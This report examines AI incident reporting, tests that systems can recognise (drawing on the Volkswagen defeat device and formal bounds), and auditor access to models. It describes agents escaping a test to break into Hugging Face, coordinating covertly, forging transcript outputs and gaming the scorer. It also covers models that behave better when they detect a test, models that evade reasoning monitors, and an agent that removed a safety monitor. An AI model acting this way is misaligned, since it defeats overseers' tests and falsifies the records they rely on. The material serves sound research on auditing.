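| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | State authorities | 72 hours |
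| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |

No US federal law clearly requires incident reports, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that explains what its law means for developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), companies that sign the code must report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and describe the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. They must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to the company.

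The definitions leave out many incidents. California's law applies to "critical safety incidents", and according to the evaluation organisation METR, it is concerned with risks such as weapons capable of mass casualties, autonomous cyberattacks and systems that evade human control. Fischer and Presta write that none of the known cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments has clearly met the threshold. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Californian officials said OpenAI did not have to report this, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

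OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report it. Fischer and Presta think this is unclear, because the break-in did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), an article by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, concludes that the incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. In late November the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

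Outsiders have learned about such incidents mostly from the companies themselves, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. Some disclosures were detailed. For example, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and let METR investigate. Others were slow. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

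GovAI, a research organisation, wants developers to report near misses as well, including those during training and testing. This would bring the rules closer to the definition in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which counts events that "did or could have caused harm". GovAI also calls for independent investigations of serious cases and for developers to share the lessons.

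Drug regulators' experience suggests that collecting more reports is not enough. During drug trials, companies must report serious unexpected reactions within 7 or 15 days, and in 2016 the FDA's drug reviewers received about 50,000 such reports, mostly on paper or as PDF files. Khozin writes that an audit found only 14% of them informative. The rest could make the important ones harder to find. Whoever receives reports of near misses from AI developers will also need a way to sort them, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, lists this among the choices the state has yet to make.

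Reports of failures are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires knowing how often people used the product. Sales and prescriptions provide an estimate of how often people use a drug, but usually only the provider of a chatbot knows how many conversations it has had.

The pharmacy would not find out through any of these AI rules whether other shops with the same chatbot had caught it giving dose advice. But if the supplier allows it and customers know about it, the pharmacy can save every conversation and have a pharmacist read 100 chosen at random each week, along with any that customers complain about. It can therefore see its product in use more easily than a drug company, which rarely sees patients take their tablets. The transcripts will show what the chatbot wrote, but not how many tablets the customer then took.

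## Systems that behave differently when tested

Test results are a guide to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. In one well-documented case, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only during the test. Regulators judged the cars by measuring the exhaust and passed them for years.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

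Regulators in the United States test a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main pattern, FTP-75, takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h. The authorities publish it so that anyone can repeat the test. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that this is fair and open, but it means manufacturers also know exactly what the car will have to do.

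*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests that engineers at West Virginia University ran on the road instead of in a laboratory. They fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on Californian motorways, in city centres and up and down a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work. California's air regulator separately tested two of the cars on its own dynamometer.

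Thompson and colleagues call the cars A, B and C. Slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the set road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
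| Passat | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the laboratory comparison | Around or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

On the road the Jetta emitted between 29 and 68 times as much nitrogen oxides as in the laboratory. Faulty instruments could not explain the difference, because when the engineers ran their portable equipment alongside the laboratory's during a test of the Passat, the readings differed by less than 20%. Cold engines could not explain it either. Emissions are highest just after a cold start, but the laboratory test included a cold start and the road drives all began with a warm engine.

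The laboratory had repeated the official test two or three times for each car and got similar results. More repetitions would have made the laboratory figure more precise but no closer to the figure on the road. Even a different laboratory test might not have revealed this gap. On a second official pattern, called US06, the Jetta's emissions were 58% above the 0.043 limit, but the Passat's were 97% below it.

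These results needed an explanation, but they did not prove that anyone had cheated. The BMW also exceeded the limit on the mountain road, and all diesel cars of this type emit more under some conditions than others. The Passat stayed below the limit at a steady 120 km/h on flat stretches of the long trip. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

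Regulators asked Volkswagen to explain it, and the company eventually admitted that the cars contained software to defeat the test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and says they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The university's project had about $69,000 in funding, and serendipity played a major role, according to CAFEE's slides.

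### What the software looked for

Contag and colleagues later obtained the engine software and worked out how it recognised a test. The software first ran the engine cleanly, in case a test was under way. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the distance it would have covered by that point in each of several known tests. A car covers less than 6 km in ten minutes at the average speed of the FTP-75 test, but almost 17 km on a motorway at 100 km/h. Once the distance was outside the limits for every known test, the software switched to dirtier settings.

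Some versions also checked the steering. Nobody needs to steer a car on a dynamometer, so if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software could rule out certain tests. Contag and colleagues found this check in software released in December 2014, after California had begun investigating. They found signs of the basic device in 406 of the 926 software files they examined.

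The designers only had to make sure the software didn't miss a real test, because running dirty during one could have exposed the scheme. If it mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car merely ran cleanly for a while. General Motors had used an even cruder sign of testing in some Cadillacs in the early 1990s. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so when a driver switched it on, the engine changed to a setting that exceeded the carbon monoxide limit.

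Volkswagen also had a motive. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the cars' soot filters would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. The dirtier settings reduced wear on the filters.

### Moore's thought experiment

Driving on a real road exposed this software, but it could not have exposed every kind. *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (Moore, 1956) uses thought experiments to study what someone can learn about a machine just by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and the state determines the output.

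Suppose a tester tries a finite set of probes on a machine *M*, restarting it before each one, and the longest probe consists of *k* inputs. A larger machine, *M*′, could contain a copy of *M* and a counter, giving the same outputs as *M* for the first *k* inputs after each start and behaving differently from the next input onwards. Every probe ends before the two machines diverge, so the test results are identical. A longer probe would expose this *M*′, but another machine with a larger counter would pass the longer test as well. A finite test therefore never shows, by itself, which of these machines is being tested.

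A simple timer can make a system behave differently when tested. Contag and colleagues found one in the software of a diesel Fiat 500X. Official emissions tests are short, so a car can run cleanly for about as long as a test lasts and then change its settings, without checking the speed or the steering wheel.

The conclusion is weaker if the tester knows how large the machine can be. Suppose the tester has a correct machine for comparison, can restart both, and knows that neither has more than *n* states. If the machines differ, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 inputs will reveal it. With a limit of ten states and two possible inputs, the tester can find out whether they differ by trying all 262,144 (2¹⁸) sequences of 18 inputs. With a limit of 20 states, there are about 275 billion sequences to try. A chatbot's memory is finite too, but even 100 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰ states, so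 knowing the limit doesn't help in practice.

Knowing how the machine was made can help much more. If the pharmacy's chatbot keeps no record of earlier conversations, it cannot count test questions asked in separate conversations. Moore's argument also shows only that *M*′ is possible, not that it is as likely as *M*. Someone would be unlikely to build in a counter that ran out just after the test unless they knew about the test and stood to gain. Volkswagen knew about its test and stood to gain, but the supplier of a chatbot that reports opening hours probably has little reason to do this.

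### How wrong a clean test can be

The snowy-road example used a formula from a theorem in Srivastava for the error that rare test conditions can cause. The theorem also applies to systems with a deliberate or accidental trigger, and its proof shows where the uncertainty comes from.

Imagine two systems. One is safe, and the other gives identical outputs except when an input contains the trigger. The trigger takes the place of snow, so ε is its share of test inputs, δ its larger share of inputs in real use, and *L* the extra harm it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester again draws *m* test inputs at random and estimates the harm in real use. The argument has four steps:

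1. A test input reveals no difference between the systems unless it contains the trigger, which has probability ε.
2. By the detection formula, all *m* inputs lack the trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. In that case both systems produce the same record, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. But the harm they do in real use differs by δ*L*. If the estimate is exactly right for one system, it is wrong by δ*L* for the other, and if it lies halfway between, it is wrong by δ*L*/2 for both.
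4. The average error over the two systems is therefore at least δ*L*/2 whenever the test misses the trigger, and the error for the worse of the two cannot be smaller than the average.

This reasoning gives a minimum of (δ*L*/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava's proof first turns the estimate into a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", which loses a factor of two and gives the more cautious formula used for the snowy roads,

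(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one test question in 100,000 but in a fifth of customers' questions, and always leads to the worst outcome. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.2 and *L* = 1. With 10,000 test questions, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, and the minimum error is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The true rate of harm in use is either 0 or 20%, and in the worse of these two cases the tester's estimate will be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. Reducing this minimum to 0.25 points takes about 300,000 questions.

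Volkswagen's software was a more extreme case. Its trigger was any drive that did not match a known test, so ε was close to zero on the dynamometer, and δ was large. The engineers learned more from a single drive through Los Angeles than they could have from any number of official tests, because driving on the road raised ε.

### What the theorem leaves open

Srivastava constructs a worst-case pair of systems, and says the theorem does not imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. The theorem also assumes that the unsafe system shows no other sign of being unsafe. A real model with a hidden aim might behave slightly oddly in other conversations too, as some of the targets in AuditBench did. But such clues may be absent or hard to interpret. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that testers who did not know whom a model secretly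 favoured did not detect its narrow hidden loyalty.

The theorem also concerns a passive tester, who takes whatever inputs the test distribution supplies. Testers normally choose their probes, and can change their approach after an interesting reply. Srivastava proves a separate result for them, in which the minimum error is only

(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With the same ε, *L* and *m* as before, this is about 0.000002, or about 20,000 times smaller. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs so that no choice of probe helps. On average, customers then come across the trigger no more often than testers do, so the system can do little harm in use. The result therefore does not show that a tester who chooses probes well must miss a trigger that is common in real use.

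A third result is much stronger but relies on a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that anyone with the function can perform but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Every genuine input carries a code that the owner of the secret has computed, and this code is the trigger. A tester without the secret cannot produce a valid code in any practical amount of time, so the trigger occurs in all real use and practically never in tests. Cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The result also requires that the tester has no other way of performing the calculation that the system uses to check the code.

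The result also assumes that the tester never sees an input from real use. If the pharmacy's website added a secret code to every customer's message, a tester who used the customer chat window would have the code added too and would see the same behaviour as customers, but a tester using a separate test account provided by the supplier might not.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model can suspect from the text alone that it is being tested. Test questions are often unusually neat, invented companies have implausible names, and a staged chance to misbehave may be too convenient. Models were already noticing tests more often when Bengio and colleagues wrote their report. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model, describes more signs that the model knew it was being tested.

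Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In work on scheming published in 2025, OpenAI found that models often realised they were being tested, and found evidence that this awareness itself made them scheme less. A low rate of scheming in a test may therefore partly reflect how artificial the test looked.

A model may behave differently when tested without any intent to deceive. Volkswagen's engineers meant to mislead the regulator, but a model may simply have learned to be cautious in strange, high-stakes scenes, much as people drive more carefully during a driving test. A model could also behave worse in a test, if it treats a staged scene as a game in which nobody can get hurt and does something it would not do to a real customer. Whatever the reason, the test gives a wrong estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

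Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers often check it for signs that the model has recognised a test. This can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An outsider such as the pharmacy usually cannot see the full reasoning anyway.

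Srivastava's formula helps show how reliably a model would have to recognise tests to hide a fault completely. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it concludes that it is in real use. That conclusion is the trigger, and ε is the chance that the model mistakes a test question for a real one. If ε is 10%, the model has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 independent questions without misbehaving. It would need an ε below about 1 in 1,400 to have a 50% chance of getting through 1,000.

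This is a demanding standard, and a model can recognise tests "often" without coming near it. But a model could meet it as Volkswagen's software did, by behaving well whenever it might be under test. It might then treat most real customers well too, and misbehave only with the fifth whose messages were unmistakably real, which would give the δ of 0.2 in the worked example. For a tester who wants to know how far recognition could distort the results, how often the model mistakes a test for real use therefore matters more than how often it can tell the two apart. That rate may differ from one kind of test to another, since questions written by the same person tend to share the same giveaways.

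### More realistic tests

A week after the Volkswagen scandal broke, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use" (Fortune, 2015). The agency already had such tests for lorries. CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on* reports that EPA official Christopher Grundler later said these tests would have caught Volkswagen's software, but the agency had concentrated its on-road testing on heavy vehicles.

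A realistic test of a chatbot includes spelling mistakes, half-finished questions, customers who change the subject, and a stock database with real products. A tester can check whether this realism matters by changing only the signs that the chatbot is being tested. The pharmacy might ask 200 dose questions in tidy English from a supplier's test account, then ask the same 200 through the public website in the words of hurried customers. If the chatbot gives dose advice far more often to the second group, the account, the wording or both made the difference. The tester can find out which by changing them separately.

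ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a similar approach for cars, in seven steps that need no access to the software. The paper applies it to two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars, looking for the changes in test conditions that led to higher emissions. As with the university's road tests, a large jump in emissions may have an innocent cause, so it is only a reason to demand an explanation from the manufacturer.

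Realism has drawbacks, and its effects can be hard to interpret. In the audits by Slater and colleagues, the target misbehaved less in some of the more realistic scenes, perhaps only because the temptations were weaker. A tester who makes a scene more realistic should check that the temptation is still as strong. Realistic tests may also become less effective over time. Volkswagen added its steering-wheel check while regulators were already asking questions, and a model trained on published descriptions of tests could likewise learn to recognise the newer ones.

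### Probes taken from real use

The tester can reuse questions that customers wrote instead of imitating them. The source of the questions can matter far more than their number. If a trigger occurs in a fifth of real questions, a random sample of 14 has a 96% chance of including it, while the 10,000 invented questions in the worked example had less than a 10% chance.

Recorded questions solve only part of the problem, because the trigger may not be in the customer's words. A conversation recorded in May and replayed in November may mention hay fever, refer to a product the shop no longer sells, or arrive through a test account. The model may detect any of these. In a long conversation, the customer's later messages reply to what the old version of the chatbot wrote, and may make no sense after the new version's answers. Testers can avoid this by replaying only the first message, but they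 will then miss faults that appear later.

Customers' messages may also contain names, illnesses and other private details. If the tester replaces these with obviously invented ones, the message may look like a test again. It is safer to use details as ordinary as the originals.

### Covert testing

EPA made its new tests realistic and kept their details secret. Grundler said the agency would not tell carmakers what the tests involved because "They don't need to know", according to DW's *Tighter US emissions tests after VW affair* (2015). Another official, quoted in Popular Science's *EPA Has ‘Long List’ Of Questions About New VW Software*, promised an "unpredictable EPA" that would vary the conditions of its tests.

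The pharmacy can easily do the same by asking friends and staff to use the chatbot from their own phones as if they were customers. If they send typical customer messages through the same website, neither the model nor the supplier has much information that would distinguish them from real customers. But the chatbot usually gets 200 questions a day, so 600 dose questions in one afternoon would stand out. Sending 20 a day would take a month, during which the supplier might update the chatbot.

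Keeping a test secret makes its results harder to check. An independent laboratory can repeat FTP-75 because it knows exactly what the test involves, and a manufacturer that fails can find out why. A regulator can preserve some of this openness by publishing the rules for choosing and marking questions while keeping the questions secret until after the test. It would then need new questions for the next test.

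Covert tests are also limited to situations a tester can safely create. A friend of the pharmacist can ask for a dose and ignore the answer. But to find out whether an AI agent with access to a company's bank account would steal from it, a tester has to risk a real theft or build an imitation bank, and the agent may notice the bank is fake.

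## What access beyond inputs and outputs adds

When testers can see more than a system's replies, their findings depend less on whether the system detects that it is being tested. The standing instructions of the pharmacy's chatbot, for example, are the same whether or not the model detects an inspector. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need such access whenever a system requires close scrutiny, and should always state how much access they had.

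### Five objections to black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why inputs and outputs are not enough. Some concern secrecy, which a supplier could end by disclosing more about the system, but others concern opacity, which would remain even after disclosure.

Testing from outside gives no general understanding of a system. Nobody can try every input, so testers choose those that seem relevant and tend to miss rare failures, such as those that need a trigger. This applies to undisclosed and opaque systems alike. Three secret if-then rules would become predictable once someone read them, but nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour by reading its weights, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem. Srivastava's theorem has since strengthened the claim that outside testing gives no general understanding, but it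 is less clear that looking inside provides it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite research from 2025 in which testers who tampered with a model's internals found dangerous abilities that questions had missed. (Casper is a co-author of both papers.) Sheshadri and colleagues, however, found that the tools in AuditBench that used internal calculations did worse than the best text-only ones. The pharmacy may not need a general understanding if a random sample of real questions gives it an acceptable bound on the rate of deviations.

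A black-box tester also cannot tell which component is at fault. If the chatbot never states a dose, the model may be declining to give one or the filter may be deleting its advice. The supplier could find out by temporarily switching off the filter, so the problem is mostly secrecy. Opacity matters only once the tester has traced the fault to the model. The study by Gao and colleagues supports this, since they needed Meta's published weights to tell which companies' versions of Llama differed from the original.

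The third objection is that results depend on which probes the tester chooses. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the fault in place. The objection holds for undisclosed and opaque systems, and later evidence strongly supports it. In the audits by Slater and colleagues, changing only the auditor's briefing greatly altered the scores for reward hacking. Deeper access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a tester who has the weights must still decide what to look for.

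Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations obtained from outside, because many methods alter the input, record the output and present a correlation as a cause, and because a model's own account of its answer often does not match how it reached it. Whether disclosure would help depends on the system. Anyone who read the formula behind COMPAS could see whether it uses race, which ProPublica could not establish from the outputs, but reading a language model's weights would not reveal why it refused a question. Contreras's finding that models describe their own traits poorly is some further reason to distrust their explanations, though it did not concern their reasons for particular answers. The objection about correlation does not apply to controlled experiments, such as the earlier comparison of two brands of ibuprofen.

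Finally, a black-box test gives little help with repairs. The developer can train the model on the examples it got wrong, but this may correct those examples without fixing the cause. Casper and colleagues point to research in which a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. This objection is mainly about opacity and matters more to developers than to customers, since the pharmacy can stop using a chatbot without knowing how to fix it. An auditor who has to judge a repair would benefit from seeing both versions of the model and the examples used to correct it. Even full access may not reveal the cause. OpenAI had its own model, code and logs when it investigated the agent that removed a safety monitor, and still had no satisfying explanation.

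### What each level could reveal about the chatbot

An ordinary chat window shows only the finished product's replies. In a hypothetical test, the pharmacy asks 600 dose questions through one, and two replies state a dose, both as a number of tablets.

If the supplier also lets the tester change the standing instructions, switch off the filter and control how the program picks its words, the tester can examine the parts of the product separately. Suppose 12 of the 600 replies state a dose once the filter is off, ten of them in milligrams. The model is then breaking the rule six times as often as customers can see, and the pharmacy is relying on a filter that misses doses given in tablets. If deleting one sentence from the instructions raises the number from 12 to 400, a careless edit would be enough to bring the dose advice back.

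Some services also report how probable each word was. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated after the words before it. If the model would begin with "Take" with a probability of 0.02, continue with "two" with a probability of 0.05 and then write "tablets" with a probability of 0.1, the probability of "Take two tablets" is

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

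A tester who can look up these three numbers needs only one calculation. A tester who sees only the replies would have to repeat the question about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing those words, according to the detection formula. The calculation covers only one wording, though, so the tester would have to calculate the probability of "Two is fine" separately.

Logs show what the system did before it replied. When the chatbot says own-brand ibuprofen is sold out, the customer can't tell whether the database returned a stock count of zero or four, or whether the chatbot checked it at all. A count of zero when there are packs on the shelf suggests a fault in the stock data, while a count of four suggests a fault in the model or the software around it. If the supplier also keeps the model's written reasoning, the tester might find a plan to recommend the dearer brand. Charnock and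 colleagues add that reasoning can help testers tell a model that will not do something from one that cannot. But models can leave out things that affected their answers, so finding no such plan doesn't prove that the model has no preference.

With the weights, a tester can search for faults without having to guess them. A program can calculate how small changes to a question would affect the probability that the system replies with a dose, keep the most promising change and repeat. The questions it finds often look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Testers without the weights can still get some benefit from this method, because attacks that researchers developed on open models have also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

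The tester can also study the numbers that the model computes while it reads a message. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only ask questions has to look for signs of this in the answers, but one who can see these numbers can train a classifier to tell from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot, the model is less likely to be treating the two differently. A tester could use the same method to examine whether the pharmacy's model distinguishes test messages from customers' messages. Neither result would be conclusive, because the classifier might miss information that is present, and the model might never use the information that the classifier finds.

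Documents on training and design are a separate kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box. A supplier could provide them without the weights, and they show what the supplier did and what it already knew. The pharmacy might learn that the training conversations came from a chain that sells only branded medicines, which it could not tell from the weights. It might also learn that the supplier's own tests had found dose advice in replies to Polish questions, which an outside tester might take weeks to discover.

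### What source code contains

Volkswagen's engine software contained explicit rules for recognising a test, so Contag and colleagues could find them by analysing the software. The program that runs a language model instead specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and it works with any suitable set of weights. Depending on the weights, the same program may produce a chatbot that refuses dose questions or one that answers them. Someone who read every line of the program without the weights would learn how many layers the network has but not what it would write about ibuprofen.

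In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for the program that runs the model, but much less so for the code of a whole product. The supplier's files may contain the standing instructions, the filter's rules, the query sent to the stock database and the name of the model in use. If someone wrote a line that reports cheap generics as sold out, a person reading those files could find it.

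Programmers also usually keep a dated record of every change to their code. The pharmacy could use this record to check whether the supplier rewrote the instructions in April. It would not include a change the model's developer made under the same model name, so the pharmacy would still need to compare April's replies with March's.

Access to code can also save an auditor time, because retraining a model to look for dormant abilities requires settings that the developer may have taken weeks or months to find.

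### What records of OpenAI's agents showed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

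The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

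The records indicate that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Someone who knew only about the break-in might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check. The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

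The researchers could not have learned this by questioning the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Even if it had been available, a newly started copy would have had no record of the messages, so any motive it gave would have been a guess.

Records can be false too. The agents developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one test of the method, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST" as the output. All the cases METR found were small trials, but a better forgery would have been harder to notice. The pharmacy should therefore prefer the database's own log, stored where the chatbot cannot alter it, to the chatbot's record of its queries.

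The agents showed little tendency to falsify their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. Reasoning may be less informative in models that have learned it is graded.

The researchers' findings also depended on which transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, and METR substantially revised its report. The researchers then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

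The text was far too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the report discloses any other removals important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. The records strongly support its findings about the agents' conduct, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much that they cannot see.

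The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigations to look for the training runs that reinforced such behaviour, though it acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Why owners withhold access

Owners have commercial reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from word probabilities alone. Competitors could copy a developer's methods for selecting training data, and an auditor who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

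Security is a stronger reason for limiting who sees some details. An evaluator who can test a filter directly may discover how to defeat it, and attackers would benefit if that knowledge leaked. If the pharmacy's supplier announced that its filter looks for milligrams, customers would know to ask for the dose in tablets. Privacy matters most for logs, since customers tell a pharmacy about their illnesses. Owners also need staff to supervise evaluators and answer their questions. These reasons justify controls on access, but not refusing every independent evaluator.

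Casper and colleagues describe several forms of supervised access. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run calculations on them through an interface. The interface needs careful design because some results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes. Alternatively, auditors can write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs those tests on the real ones. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Outside AI, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle companies' secrets under duties of confidentiality and rules against conflicts of interest.

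Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for word probabilities, some view of the model's internals and the chance to retrain it. They would reserve full access to the internals for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A drawback of longer testing is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

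These arrangements do not help people who test without an invitation. A provider's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, and the provider may close a tester's account or threaten to sue. Some researchers have proposed a safe harbour, in which providers promise not to take either step against testers who act in good faith, protect users' data and report serious faults responsibly. The promise would matter more to someone staging a conflict than to a pharmacy asking about cough syrup, because staging a conflict is more likely to break the terms of use.

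### What the European Commission may demand

In the European Union, access no longer depends entirely on the developer's consent. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model under the AI Act either when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with penalties that include fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

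Article 92 names only two forms of access, an interface for sending requests to the model and the source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may also ask for the weights, access to the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. It may demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

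The regulation also allows the Commission to have the provider switch off any logging that could record the Commission's tests. The provider then could not collect the questions and train the model to answer them, which addresses one weakness of announced tests.

These powers would help the pharmacy only indirectly. If its supplier built the chatbot on another company's model, Article 92 would cover that model but not the standing instructions and filter around it. But the supplier could complain about the model's provider through a channel the AI Office has set up for businesses in its position, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

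The Commission has so far made more use of its power to demand information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had hacked other organisations, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

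On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By that account, it had not yet used Article 92 to examine either company's models. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly.

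The United States has relied more on cooperation. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, as has the UK's AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites these tests as examples of deeper access, but says outside testers' access generally depends on the developer's discretion. Such testers can negotiate for the weights or logs and publicly report a refusal, whereas the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses a lawful demand.
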